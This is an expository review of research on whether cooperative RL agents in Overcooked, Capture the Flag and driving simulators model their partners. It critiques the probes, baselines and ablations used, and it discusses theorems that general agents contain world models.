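Researchers often use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, where an agent has to work with a partner it has never met. Agents trained in self-play often do this badly. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that most of these failures happen because a new partner takes slightly different paths or puts a plate on a different counter, which creates a situation the agent has never seen. Coping well with a new partner therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has a model of that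 partner.

Gessler and colleagues tested this by collecting states from games between independently trained agents, then starting self-play episodes from those states, so no agent trained with another agent's policy. In Counter Circuit, ordinary self-play agents scored 163 when paired with themselves and 59 with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with the added starting states scored 184 and 140. Experience of more situations thus removed much of the gap, so CECP's success with unfamiliar partners does not by itself show that it predicts them.

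### How CECP trains its cooperator

CECP builds on *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* by Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025). They trained one agent only in self-play, across a huge number of computer-generated kitchens, and found that it cooperated better with new partners. This method, CEC, is the main comparison in the CECP study. Jha and colleagues also combined varied kitchens with a noisy partner, but the resulting agents learned more slowly and scored only 28 with new partners in the standard kitchens, compared with 131 for CEC.

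Zhang and colleagues vary the partners differently. They train six agents in self-play across generated kitchens and save each one early, midway and late in its training. This gives 18 partners, ranging from clumsy to competent. The partners also have different habits. For example, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise when they are in the bottom-left corner of Coordination Ring, facing up and holding an onion.

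The cooperator then trains with these partners, whose policies no longer change, so the problem of a partner that is still learning does not arise. At each step, a recurrent encoder $q_\phi$ turns the history of observations $\tau_{0:t}$ into a latent state of 256 numbers:

$$z_t = q_\phi(\tau_{0:t})$$

Here $z_t$ is the whole latent state, whereas in DreamerV2 it was only the random part. Two output networks use it. The policy head gives a probability for each of the cooperator's actions. The prediction head receives $z_t$ and the cooperator's chosen action $a^c_t$, and predicts the next state of the kitchen. Its training loss is

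$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a^c_t)\right]$$

This is the same kind of score as in the earlier corridor example, but for the whole kitchen. The full objective subtracts this loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the expected reward:

$$J = J_{\text{reward}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$$

The encoder and prediction head form a world model, but the agent never uses it to simulate future steps. The agent learns its policy with PPO from real games, and the policy head doesn't receive the predictions. The world model can influence the policy only by shaping the latent state that both heads share. Unlike in DreamerV2, policy training also shapes that latent state, so the latent state may encode information about a partner because that information helps the agent get more reward.

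Zhang and colleagues excluded the five standard kitchens and 100 generated ones from CECP's training. CECP still outscored rival methods that had trained separately on each standard kitchen. In the 100 generated kitchens, those rivals failed, and CECP also outperformed CEC.

Seventy-three people were then each assigned to either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and played a 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent in random order. CECP had the highest average score. Participants also rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the other agents.

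### Reading a move from the predicted kitchen

To check whether the world model predicts the partner, Zhang and colleagues use the prediction head directly. At each step of a game:

1. The encoder updates the latent state with the current observation.
2. The policy head picks the cooperator's own action.
3. The prediction head receives the latent state and that action, and produces the next kitchen.
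4. The researchers find the partner in the predicted kitchen and subtract its current position.
5. They translate the difference into a move. One cell to the right means "right", and no difference means "stay".
6. They compare this with what the partner did.

Suppose the partner is in column 3, row 2 and the predicted kitchen shows it in column 3, row 1. If rows are numbered from the top, the predicted move is "up".

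This readout uses no classifier trained on the partner's moves, so it avoids the main weakness of the future-position probe discussed for Pong. The current observation also doesn't contain the partner's next move, because both cooks choose their actions at the same moment.

However, the readout misses much of what a cook does. A partner that puts an onion in a pot, turns to face a counter, bumps into the other cook or waits for soup stays in the same cell, so the readout classifies all of these as "stay". Zhang and colleagues publish an example in which the predicted kitchen correctly shows the partner adding an onion to a pot. This is arguably more impressive than predicting a step to the left, but it would still count as "stay". A finer readout would also compare what each cook is holding and how many onions are in each pot.

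CECP predicted the movements of AI partners well above chance throughout the episode, and those of human partners above chance. It had not trained with these people or in these kitchens, so its forecasts generalise to some extent to new partners and kitchens. Its forecasts were more accurate in games where the human and CECP scored higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more skilled players are easier to predict.

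That correlation could have other explanations. Accurate forecasts may go along with a latent state that helps CECP cooperate, which would raise the score. The correlation may also come from differences between the two kitchens, since each participant played in only one. If one kitchen allows higher scores and also has longer straight corridors, pooling the games would produce a correlation even if skill made no difference within either kitchen. Calculating the correlation separately for each kitchen would rule this out.

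### What "above chance" leaves open

Zhang and colleagues don't define chance for these movements. A random guess among the five possible outcomes is right 20% of the time, but rules much simpler than a model of the partner can be right far more often.

In a hypothetical layout, a cook works in a corridor four cells long, with a pile of onions on the counter above the left end and a pot on the counter above the right end. The cook carries an onion three cells to the right, turns up, drops it in the pot, walks three cells back, turns up and takes another onion. Each turn, drop and pickup takes one step without movement, so the loop has ten steps. Four simple rules for predicting the cook's next move would score as follows.

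| Rule | Correct predictions per loop |
|---|---|
| Guess at random | 2 of 10 on average |
| Always predict "stay" | 4 of 10 |
| Repeat the last movement | 6 of 10 |
| Predict a step forward if the cell ahead is free, otherwise "stay" | 8 of 10 |

An accuracy of 55% would be far above 20%, but below that of a rule that repeats the partner's last movement. CECP could easily learn such a rule, because its memory can retain the partner's last position and the usual encoding of an Overcooked kitchen also includes the direction each cook is facing.

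The correlation with human scores may have a similar explanation. A skilled player walks straight to the next counter, while a beginner hesitates and turns back, so even the rule that repeats the last movement would probably predict skilled players better than beginners.

In the corridor, the forward-step rule is wrong only when the cook sets off after using the onion pile or the pot. Those are also the moments when information about the cook's next goal would help a model predict its move. A researcher could score CECP on just these moments in the existing recordings. If the partner has picked up an onion and can walk left to a full pot or right to an empty one, a model that has learned the task should predict that it will go right. Success on many such choices in a kitchen the model has never seen would be some evidence for the goal claim, but high overall accuracy is not, because most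 steps involve no choice.

The readout also cannot support the response claim, because it covers only one step and the partner can't react until the next.

### Does accurate prediction require modelling the partner?

Zhang and colleagues make a stronger version of the argument from Ndousse and colleagues. They write that minimising the loss requires the encoder to capture information about partner behaviour, because the next state depends on the partner's action. This is true at a perfect minimum, provided the partner's behaviour is at all predictable. But a trained network never reaches the minimum exactly, and the partner is a very small part of what the network must predict.

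The prediction head outputs a 9-by-9 grid with 26 layers, each of which records one kind of fact, such as where the pots are. That makes $9 \times 9 \times 26 = 2{,}106$ entries, many of which never change during a game. Jha and colleagues fill the unused part of the grid with walls. Coordination Ring is 5 by 5, according to Multi-User Gymnasium's *overcooked client side*, the documentation for a browser version of the game, so 56 of the 81 cells are padding. Counters, pots and onion piles don't move either.

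In the usual encoding, one layer marks the partner's position and another marks the direction it is facing, at the same cell. When the partner moves forward one cell, both marks move with it, which changes four entries, or about 0.2% of the grid. If the partner does this on half of all time steps, a model that always predicts it will stay still gets an average of two of these entries wrong per step. The model could therefore predict 99.9% of the grid correctly without predicting any of the partner's movements.

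The same calculation gives a larger figure for Ndousse and colleagues' novice. Its view covers 7 by 7 tiles, so an expert that moves one tile changes about 4% of the image. This makes their argument somewhat more persuasive for their own game, at least when an expert is in view.

As with DreamerV2's static backgrounds, though, once the network has learned to copy the walls and counters, the partner may account for much of the remaining error. The loss weight $\lambda$ also matters, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 1,000.

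Take a model that gets everything right except the partner's position, for which it gives each of the five possible cells a probability of 0.2. If the loss scores each cell separately, the expected loss per cell is

$$-0.2\ln 0.2 - 0.8\ln 0.8 \approx 0.50$$

The five cells together contribute about 2.5 to the loss before weighting. Averaged over all 2,106 entries, this is 0.0012, which the weight of 1,000 raises to 1.2. If the loss sums the entries instead, the weighted contribution is about 2,500. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which they did, though a weight as large as 1,000 suggests an average. In both cases, the contribution is large enough for training to push the model towards predicting the partner.

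Training rewards a model much less for distinguishing between partners. Suppose that in some situation a late-stage partner goes to the pot 90% of the time and an early-stage partner 50% of the time, and that both kinds are equally common. A model that can't tell them apart should predict 70%, which gives an average loss of about 0.61 nats. For a model that can tell them apart, the loss is 0.33 nats with the late-stage partner and 0.69 with the early-stage one, or 0.51 on average. Recognising the partner therefore reduces the loss by only 0.10 nats, and only in situations where the two kinds behave differently.

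The argument therefore gives a good reason to expect the latent state to contain some information about typical partner behaviour, and a weaker reason to expect it to contain information about the particular partner. It can't replace measurement, so the movement readout is useful despite its vague baseline.

### Decoding the partner's skill

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, which no single observation directly shows. They paired a CECP agent with each partner for 20 episodes and recorded the latent state at every step. For each time step, they fitted a linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the three groups, and tested it with five-fold cross-validation.

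Chance accuracy is one in three if the three stages are equally common. The probe did better than chance for the CECP agent shown as an example, and its accuracy rose during the episode, as expected if the agent gathers evidence about its partner. The same kind of probe on a CEC agent's hidden layer showed no such pattern.

Another plot shows the latent state over time using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Unlike t-SNE, it doesn't adjust distances to local crowding, so it can't create gaps between groups in the same way. The paths for early-stage and late-stage partners gradually moved apart during the episode.

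Differences in the state of the kitchen could explain both results. After 100 steps with a clumsy partner, the pots may be emptier and onions may be lying on the counters. The latent state encodes the current kitchen, so a probe could predict the partner's skill from the pots and counters even if the agent remembered nothing about the partner's behaviour. These differences would grow over the episode, which would also raise the probe's accuracy. Training the same probe on the current observation alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from the kitchen.

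Even if the information concerns behaviour, the comparison with CEC doesn't show that next-state prediction caused CECP to encode it, because CEC has no prediction loss and also never trained with partners of different skill. Testing the two factors separately requires four agents, one for each combination.

| | Trained only with itself | Trained with varied partners |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction loss | CEC: little sign of skill information | Trained, but no skill probe reported |
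| Prediction loss | No result reported | CECP: skill information found |

The partner pool alone could be responsible. An agent that plays only with itself always has a partner of its own ability, so it has no reason to estimate skill. An agent with varied partners can get more reward by adapting to them, and it may learn to do so from reward alone. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports that recurrent agents can learn to model their partners without any prediction training. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of CECP without the prediction loss to compare scores, so running the skill probe on it would take little extra work.

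Zhang and colleagues also applied the skill probe to the games with people, and they describe a loose match between its classifications and participants' experience with Overcooked. On average, participants classified as late-stage partners reported the most experience. The probe had learned only from AI partners, so the match can't come just from recognising those individual agents. But participants rated their familiarity with the video game on a five-point scale, which is a rough guide to how well they would play this version.

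Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the latent state captures broad skill rather than what a specific partner intends to do. Knowing that a partner is competent is not enough to predict whether it will go clockwise or anticlockwise around Coordination Ring. For a more demanding test, a researcher could pair CECP with late-stage partners from the paper's pool that have different habits, wait until each has shown its preferred direction, and check whether the predicted kitchens differ when the scene is the same.

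### Does the cooperator act differently with different partners?

A similar but separate experiment measured the cooperator's own actions rather than its predictions. From 8,000 episodes, Zhang and colleagues selected states that a CECP agent had visited more than ten times with partners from each training stage, excluding the first ten steps of every episode. They then tested whether the agent's actions in the same state depended on the partner's stage.

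Their measure is mutual information, which is zero if the action probabilities are the same for all three stages and grows as they diverge. If $\pi(a \mid s, k)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ with a partner from stage $k$, and $\bar{\pi}(a \mid s)$ is the average over the three stages, then

$$I = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k} \text{KL}\big(\pi(a \mid s, k)\,\|\,\bar{\pi}(a \mid s)\big)$$

For instance, if the agent drops its onion in the nearest pot 80% of the time with a late-stage partner, 50% with a middle-stage partner and 20% with an early-stage partner, and otherwise moves up, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits.

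Small samples produce some mutual information by chance, so Zhang and colleagues shuffled the stage labels among whole episodes 1,000 times and recalculated it each time. The real value was significantly higher than the shuffled values for all eight CECP agents in all five standard kitchens.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, from Coordination Ring, the upper pot contains two onions, the right pot contains one, and the cooperator is next to the right pot, holding another. The cooperator tends to put its onion in the right pot when its partner is late-stage, but to turn towards the upper pot and complete that soup when its partner is early-stage. Zhang and colleagues interpret the first choice as a sign that the cooperator expects a competent partner to bring the third onion.

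This experiment holds the visible kitchen constant, so a difference in mess can't explain the result. The agent's memory must contain something that affects its choice and differs between partners, but that could be the elapsed time. A kitchen with three onions in its pots may appear after 30 steps with a competent partner and after 120 with a clumsy one, and a recurrent network can track elapsed time. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it breaks the connection between stage and time along with everything else. Comparing only visits at similar time steps would help.

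A researcher could test this more directly by pausing two games in the same state at the same step, one with an early-stage partner and one with a late-stage partner, and swapping the cooperator's memories. Both heads depend on the resulting latent state, so one swap would test the policy and the world model together. If the cooperator turned towards the upper pot but predicted the same partner move, the swapped information would affect its action but not its forecast. If its action and forecast both changed in the way the real partners differ, that would support the partner-specific claim.

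### Removing the prediction loss

When Zhang and colleagues trained the cooperator without next-state prediction, it scored clearly lower with new AI partners throughout training. Both versions trained with varied partners, so the difference comes from the prediction loss. Learning to predict the next state therefore improves cooperation, but the comparison doesn't show whether predicting the partner causes the improvement.

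The prediction head also has to learn how pots fill up, how long soup takes to cook and what happens when a cook interacts with a counter, all of which is useful in an unfamiliar kitchen, whoever the partner is. Ndousse and colleagues' novices got part of the benefit from just reproducing the current image. Zhang and colleagues report no equivalent control.

Training another cooperator could separate the benefit of predicting the partner from the benefit of learning the rules of the kitchen. Its loss would exclude the layers that show the partner's position and direction, as well as any change the partner makes to a pot or counter, but the network would still learn the rules from the results of its own actions. If it scored as well as the full version, predicting the partner would have contributed little to CECP's success. If its scores fell to the level of the version without a prediction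 loss, most of the benefit would come from predicting what the partner does.

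## Partner information in Overcooked agents that have no world model

CECP trained with both a prediction loss and a varied set of partners, so it is unclear which of the two led its latent state to encode partners' skill. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, by Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, studies agents that learned Overcooked from reward alone, with no prediction loss. Their memories still came to contain information about how fast each partner worked. Finding such information in a world model therefore doesn't show that it came from learning to predict the next state.

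### Probing Capture the Flag agents

Researchers had previously looked for information about other players in the memory of model-free agents. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play a three-dimensional video game where two teams try to steal each other's flags. Each team had two players in training, and a player could tag an opponent to send it back to its own base. Thirty agents learned from images and game points over about 450,000 games, playing as one another's teammates and opponents.

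Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?". They applied each question at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 facts. They counted an agent as knowing a fact if a logistic regression, a linear classifier for yes-or-no questions, could accurately predict it from the agent's internal state. They trained these probes on 4.5 million game situations and kept whole games together when they split the data, which prevents the leakage between neighbouring frames discussed for Pong. They also probed an untrained agent as a control.

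Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random "yes" moment above a random "no" moment, so guessing scores 50%. On whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the probe scored 91% for the main agent and 70% for a baseline trained in self-play. One neuron was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information was spread over many neurons after 45,000 games and concentrated in one by about 200,000. Another neuron encoded whether an opponent was holding a flag. Knowledge about the teammate's situation appeared later in training than immediately useful knowledge about flags.

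These neurons are not evidence that the agents had learned how other players behave, because they encode who currently holds a flag, and the screen displays the flags' status. In one example, the neuron for an opponent with a flag became sensitive to the on-screen information after the agent's team had tagged the carrier and recovered the flag.

Jaderberg and colleagues write that the knowledge emerged "purely through RL-based training", but this training encouraged the agents to keep track of other players. Six of the 13 events that could change an agent's reward were things a teammate or opponent did with a flag, and an extra objective trained the agents to predict upcoming rewards.

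### An agent that assigns its partner's work

Mon-Williams and colleagues used a simpler agent with no such extra objective. Its core is a gated recurrent unit (a standard recurrent network) with a memory of 128 numbers. The agent trained with PPO for 15 million steps. It received a reward for each soup delivered and, during the first 5 million steps, smaller rewards for intermediate actions such as putting onions in the pot.

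Its partners no longer learn. They all share the same two networks, one for putting ingredients in the pot and one for serving the soup, and differ only in speed. A partner's cooldown for a subtask is the number of steps between its actions, so a lower cooldown means a faster partner. In training, Mon-Williams and colleagues drew the two cooldowns independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, which gives 36 kinds of partner. In testing, they drew them from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10.

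Test partners can therefore be faster or slower than any in training, but they follow the same policy for each subtask as the training partners. They are only mildly novel, because they have none of the unfamiliar habits that cause most failures with new partners in Overcooked.

The agent has an extra action that sets which subtask its partner works on. If its partner is quick with ingredients but slow at serving, the agent does best to leave the ingredients to the partner and serve the soup itself. The agent can't see the cooldowns, so it has to infer them from what the partner does. Mon-Williams and colleagues also had to slow the agent down to make this inference necessary, because a faster agent learned a policy that didn't depend on the partner's abilities.

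### New partners and a change of partner

In the first experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with two others in five small kitchens. One was a feedforward network, which has no memory. The other had the same recurrent network but trained with only one partner. The recurrent agent trained with varied partners delivered the most soup. Compared with the other agents' partners, its partners also spent more of their time on the subtask they were faster at.

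For the second experiment, the researchers trained an agent in games where, half of the time, the partner changed at a random moment. They then tested it in 600-step games in three kitchens. The agent started each game with a partner that was fast with ingredients and slow at serving, and at step 300 they swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths. They expected the rate of soup delivery to drop at the switch and recover only if the agent adapted. The rate recovered, and the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving.

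This second test replaces the partner at step 300 and changes nothing else in the kitchen, so the agent's later change of plan must be a response to how the new partner works. This rules out an explanation that was a problem for the CECP skill probe.

The response may not require much memory, though. An agent could leave its partner on the current subtask as long as the partner acts at least once every five steps, and otherwise switch it to the other subtask. Under this crude rule, a partner with cooldowns of 2 and 8 soon ends up on its faster subtask and stays there. If its speeds are reversed, the agent reassigns it within a few steps. This agent would pass both tests while remembering only the last five steps.

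Testing with partners that have cooldowns of 8 and 10 would show whether the agent follows the rule. Both speeds count as too slow under the rule, so an agent following it would keep moving the partner back and forth between subtasks, whereas an agent that had estimated both speeds could leave the partner on the better one. Both values were in the test set, so Mon-Williams and colleagues may already have the recordings needed to check this.

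### Less information in agents without influence

To find out what the agents' memories contained, the researchers trained recurrent agents under three conditions: with varied partners and control over their subtask, with a single partner, and with varied partners but no control over their subtask. They then recorded each agent's hidden states in 20 games with each of 46 partners in each of five kitchens, for a total of 4,600 games per condition.

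They averaged each agent's hidden states over the last 50 steps of every game and plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP, which has much the same purpose as t-SNE and similar limits. They coloured each point by the difference between the partner's speeds at the two subtasks. The colours were well ordered for the agent with varied partners and control over them, less ordered for the agent trained with a single partner, and least ordered for the agent without control.

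Linear probes gave the same ranking. Each probe classified the partner's speed at one subtask from the agent's hidden states, averaged over the game up to step $t$. At the start of the game, the probes did no better than a baseline. Their accuracy then rose in all three conditions, most for the agent that had varied partners and could influence them, and least for the agent that could not influence its partners.

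The agent without control trained with the full range of partners, yet a probe could read less about their speed from its memory than from the memory of an agent that trained with only one. This last result is the most surprising in the study. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner modelling emerges when agents can influence what their partner does. Their explanation is plausible, because an agent that can't reassign its partner has less use for knowing the partner's speed.

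But control over the partner affects when the agent can learn about it, as well as the agent's motives. An agent with control can try its partner at both subtasks within the first few dozen steps, while an agent without control has to wait for the partner to switch. Mon-Williams and colleagues had the partner change subtask halfway through, so that the agent could observe both. If this happened halfway through each game, then for the first half the agent had no evidence about one of the two speeds, and a probe of its memory could not predict that speed better than chance.

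An agent's control over its partner also has visible effects. Once the agent has assigned serving to a partner that is fast at it, the partner carries soup around, and any network that encodes the current scene will encode this. A probe can then infer the partner's better subtask from what the partner is carrying. The agent must have learned something about the partner to make the assignment, but afterwards the probe may be detecting the result of that decision rather than a stored estimate of the partner's speed.

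Feeding identical recorded games to all three networks would remove both differences. The memory depends only on the observations and its own previous value, so the networks don't need to choose the actions. If the agent trained without control still had the least decodable memory, its lower decodability would have to come from what it learned in training.

A further experiment would connect this result to world models by adding only a prediction loss to the agent without control. This loss trains an agent to anticipate its partner's moves whether or not it can do anything about them, so the experiment would show whether learning to predict can make up for the missing incentive. If the partner's speed then became much easier to decode, a world model would have a clear advantage over reward alone in situations where an agent can only watch.

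### What the probe's controls leave out

The baseline for the probes used random vectors with the true labels. It shows how well a probe does when its input contains no information about the labels, so beating it shows only that the hidden states contain some.

An untrained recurrent network would be a much better control, like the untrained agent that Jaderberg and colleagues included. Even with random weights, a recurrent network's state depends on what it has recently observed. A slow partner leaves pots half full and stands still for longer, and the untrained network's state would carry some trace of this. The probe could partly decode partners' speed from the memory of the agent trained with a single partner, even though its training did not require it to tell partners apart, which suggests how large such a trace can be. Only the additional accuracy for the agent trained with varied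 partners is evidence that the network learned something from training with them.

Averaging the hidden states may also produce some of the partner information that the conclusion attributes to the agent. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 whenever the partner has just acted and 0 otherwise. Its average is about 0.33 with a partner that acts every third step and about 0.11 with one that acts every ninth step. A probe could read the partner's speed from these averages, even though the agent's memory doesn't contain it at any single step. Running the probe on the hidden state from one step would avoid this problem. Probing the feedforward agent's averaged activity would test for it, because that agent has no memory and any speed decoded must come from the averaging.

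Another weakness is that the training and test sets contain the same partners, with 16 of each partner's 20 games used for training and four for testing. The probe could therefore learn to recognise 46 individual partners instead of detecting a general scale of speed. A linear classifier in 128 dimensions can generally assign any labels to 46 points, so if games with the same partner form tight groups, a probe could learn random labels for the partners and still do well on the test games.

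That would undermine the claim that the agent represents speed as such, although the groups would still reflect differences between partners. Training the probe without any games in which the partner has cooldowns of, say, 3 and 8, then testing it on those games, would show whether it can predict the two speeds in a new combination.

It is also hard to tell how stable the differences between the three conditions are. For the main comparisons, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained five runs in each kitchen and kept the one with the highest score. This is reasonable for studying successful agents, but an agent from another run with the same reward might store less about its partners.

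Finally, they never altered a hidden state, so they have not shown that the decoded information affects what the agent does. They suggest a future experiment that could show this. An agent would start a new game with the memory it had at the end of an earlier game with the same partner, and be compared with an agent that starts afresh. If the earlier memory helps, it contains something useful.

That could just be information about the kitchen, so the experiment also needs memory transplants from games with different partners, like the swap suggested for CECP. If an agent given memory from a game with a slow server at first gives a fast server the wrong subtask, it is acting on information about the slow server.

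### Agents that cannot see their partner

In the third experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues used a "blind" agent that observed only its own position, the direction it faced and the object it held, so it never saw its partner. The partner now only prepared ingredients, and how often it took a random action instead of a good one varied from game to game. The six test partners acted randomly 0, 5, 10, 90, 95 or 100% of the time.

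| Blind agent | Average soups per game |
|---|---|
| Recurrent, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
| Recurrent, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| Feedforward, without memory | 1.08 |

Mon-Williams and colleagues interpret the first score as a sign that partner models emerge even without sight. However, they do not report probing the blind agents' memories, so their only evidence is the agents' scores and behaviour.

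The feedforward agent's low score is weak evidence about partner models, because the agent would struggle to make soup with any partner. Without sight or memory, an agent standing at the pot with a dish can't distinguish having just arrived from having waited for 20 steps.

The agent trained with one partner is a fairer comparison, but its average could arise in different ways. Three of the test partners are nearly perfect and three are nearly random. If an agent had learned to rely on a good partner, it might deliver 11 soups with each of the good ones and 0.6 with each of the others, an average of 5.8. An agent that had learned to do all the cooking itself might deliver 9.43 with every partner, and would have the higher average without any information about its partner.

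Mon-Williams and colleagues expected the blind agent to do more of the work when its partner was less capable. Counting the onions that the agent itself puts in the pot would test this directly. If it adds many more with a random partner than with a good one, it has detected the difference between the partners, perhaps from how often it finds the soup ready.

The blind agents had no subtask to assign, because their partner had only one job. If they did learn about their partners, then an agent can do so without controlling its partner's work. It may be enough that the agent's best action depends on who the partner is, which is closer to the "when it matters" in the paper's title.

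### Do general agents have to contain a world model?

In Overcooked, agents acquired information about their partners when it helped them earn reward. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Such an agent's policy must contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment works, even if nobody trained the agent to predict anything.

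The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The agent must be competent, meaning that for every such goal its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible policy.

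The proof works by offering the agent bets about its environment. Take the two apples again, where in a certain state $s$ the other agent goes left with probability 0.7. Our agent gets the goal of returning to $s$ ten times and waiting there each time. It succeeds in either of two ways, and has to commit to one with its first action:

- the other agent goes left on at most $r$ of the ten occasions, or
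- it goes left on more than $r$ of them.

With $r = 6$, the first outcome has a probability of 0.35, so a perfect agent bets on the second. With $r = 7$, the first has a probability of 0.62, so it bets on the first. Someone who sees only that the agent's choice flips between 6 and 7 can work out that the probability of going left is between about 0.64 and 0.74. Longer sequences narrow the range. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ the estimate, then

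$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.7$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07. The agent can miss rare events entirely, because for an event with probability 0.01 the formula allows an error of about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. In the earlier example with a lone apple, a difference this large in the chance that the partner eats it was enough to change the best decision.

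Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent good only at goals about the next step need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. They stress that the theorem shows that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

### Fixed, unfamiliar and learning partners

The theorem does not treat other agents separately, but its assumptions determine which cases it covers. If the other agent follows a fixed policy $\pi(b \mid s)$ that depends only on the visible state, that policy is part of the environment's transition probabilities, as in the derivation of $\hat{p}(s' \mid s, a)$. A sufficiently general agent must then contain information about the other agent's policy, but only as part of the sum over the other agent's moves. If two of those moves always lead to the same next state, the theorem does not require the agent to distinguish them.

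Some of the games in this field don't qualify even with a fixed partner. In the apple patch, no apples grow back once the agents have eaten the last one, so an empty patch can never become full again.

Partners whose type is hidden, like those of Mon-Williams and colleagues, are a harder case. No sequence of actions turns a slow partner into a fast one, so parts of the state space are cut off from each other. Treating each type of partner as a separate environment breaks the competence assumption, because the agent has to choose between bets with its first action, before a new partner has done anything. If one type goes left 90% of the time and another 10%, no deterministic agent can choose well for both types between "left at most five times out of ten" and "left more than five times".

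*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, if $\delta$ is below one half. The environment must still be finite and unchanging, with every state reachable from every other. An environment that includes a partner whose hidden type can switch back and forth during a game could meet these conditions.

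However, the goals in this version refer to the true state of the environment, and the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that after the first action, the optimal policy for these goals can move at random. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem by having accurate information about how each type of partner behaves, without ever recognising which type it is facing. That supports a habit claim for each type, but not the partner-specific claim. Cifuentes also notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent need not know the underlying environment at all.

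Neither theorem covers partners that are still learning, because their changing policies change the transition probabilities. Adding the partner's network weights to the state would make these probabilities constant again, but a learning partner may never return to its earlier weights, in which case some states could not be reached from others.

The Overcooked agents are also not general in the sense the theorems require. They have one goal, delivering soup, and can't accept another. Neither theorem therefore implies that they contain a world model, and the finding that agents without influence stored so little about their partners contradicts neither theorem.

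The idea behind the proof could still help in studying these agents, because assigning a partner's subtask is also a choice between two alternatives. One could fix a partner's cooldown for serving at 4, vary its cooldown for ingredients from 0 to 10, and record the ingredient cooldown at which the agent's assignment after 200 steps changes. Simulating both assignments for every partner would show where it should change. An agent whose assignment changes at the right point has estimated its partner's speed accurately enough to act on it, whether or not a linear probe can find that estimate in its memory.

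## Whether predictions about other vehicles shape a driving network's plan

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) edited the internal states of three driving networks. They changed a network's internal prediction of where another car would soon be, then checked whether the network's plan for its own car also changed. Mon-Williams and colleagues never altered their Overcooked agents' memories in this way.

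Only one of the three networks learned by reinforcement learning, and none is a world model trained that way.

| Network | How it learned | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | By copying recorded human drivers | Its own next action |
| RL | By self-play with PPO in a simulator | Its own next action |
| SMART | By imitating recorded traffic | Future paths of up to 32 vehicles |

The RL network is a model-free agent. SMART comes closest to a world model, since it predicts how a whole scene will develop, but it learned from recordings. All three used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second recordings of real traffic at ten time steps per second. The largest behaviour-cloning network trained on 80,000 scenes and the largest RL network on 10,000. In new scenes, the behaviour-cloning network's rate of collision with other vehicles was 7.3% and the RL network's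 was 2.3%.

### Decoding two kinds of future position

Jeon and colleagues laid an 8-by-8 grid over the area around the network's own car, with cells 12.5 metres wide. They trained linear probes to predict which cell a vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. One set of probes was for surrounding vehicles and another was for the network's own car, whose future positions they treat as its plan. They probed an early and a late attention layer of the behaviour-cloning network, but only an early layer of the RL network when predicting other vehicles.

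The score is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare cells as much weight as common ones. The table shows how far each probe outscored a linear probe on the network's raw input.

| Network | Vehicle | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Other | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| RL | Other | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.006 | −0.008 |
| Behaviour cloning | Own | 0.170 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 0.180 |
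| RL | Own | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.339 | 0.277 |

Both networks contain much more decodable information about their own car's future than about other vehicles' futures. For behaviour cloning, the full score for other vehicles stayed below 0.10, while the score for its own car exceeded 0.50. After training on 1,000 scenes, the RL network had an advantage of 0.068 over the raw input at four seconds. This advantage disappeared by 10,000 scenes, although the network drove better. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the network increasingly favours the near future.

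Even the gains at one second may not require much knowledge of drivers. The RL network receives each car's speed as a single number, and a linear probe on that input can't multiply speed by direction to work out where a car would be if it kept the same speed and direction. A network that did only this calculation could beat the baseline.

### Late predictions and hard scenes

Jeon and colleagues then compared the probes' predictions shortly before collisions with the average over whole episodes, using the predicted probability of another vehicle being in each cell. In the behaviour-cloning network, the probability close to its own car rose clearly only in the last second before the crash. The RL network showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had too little data. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the networks recognise the dangerous vehicle too late to avoid it.

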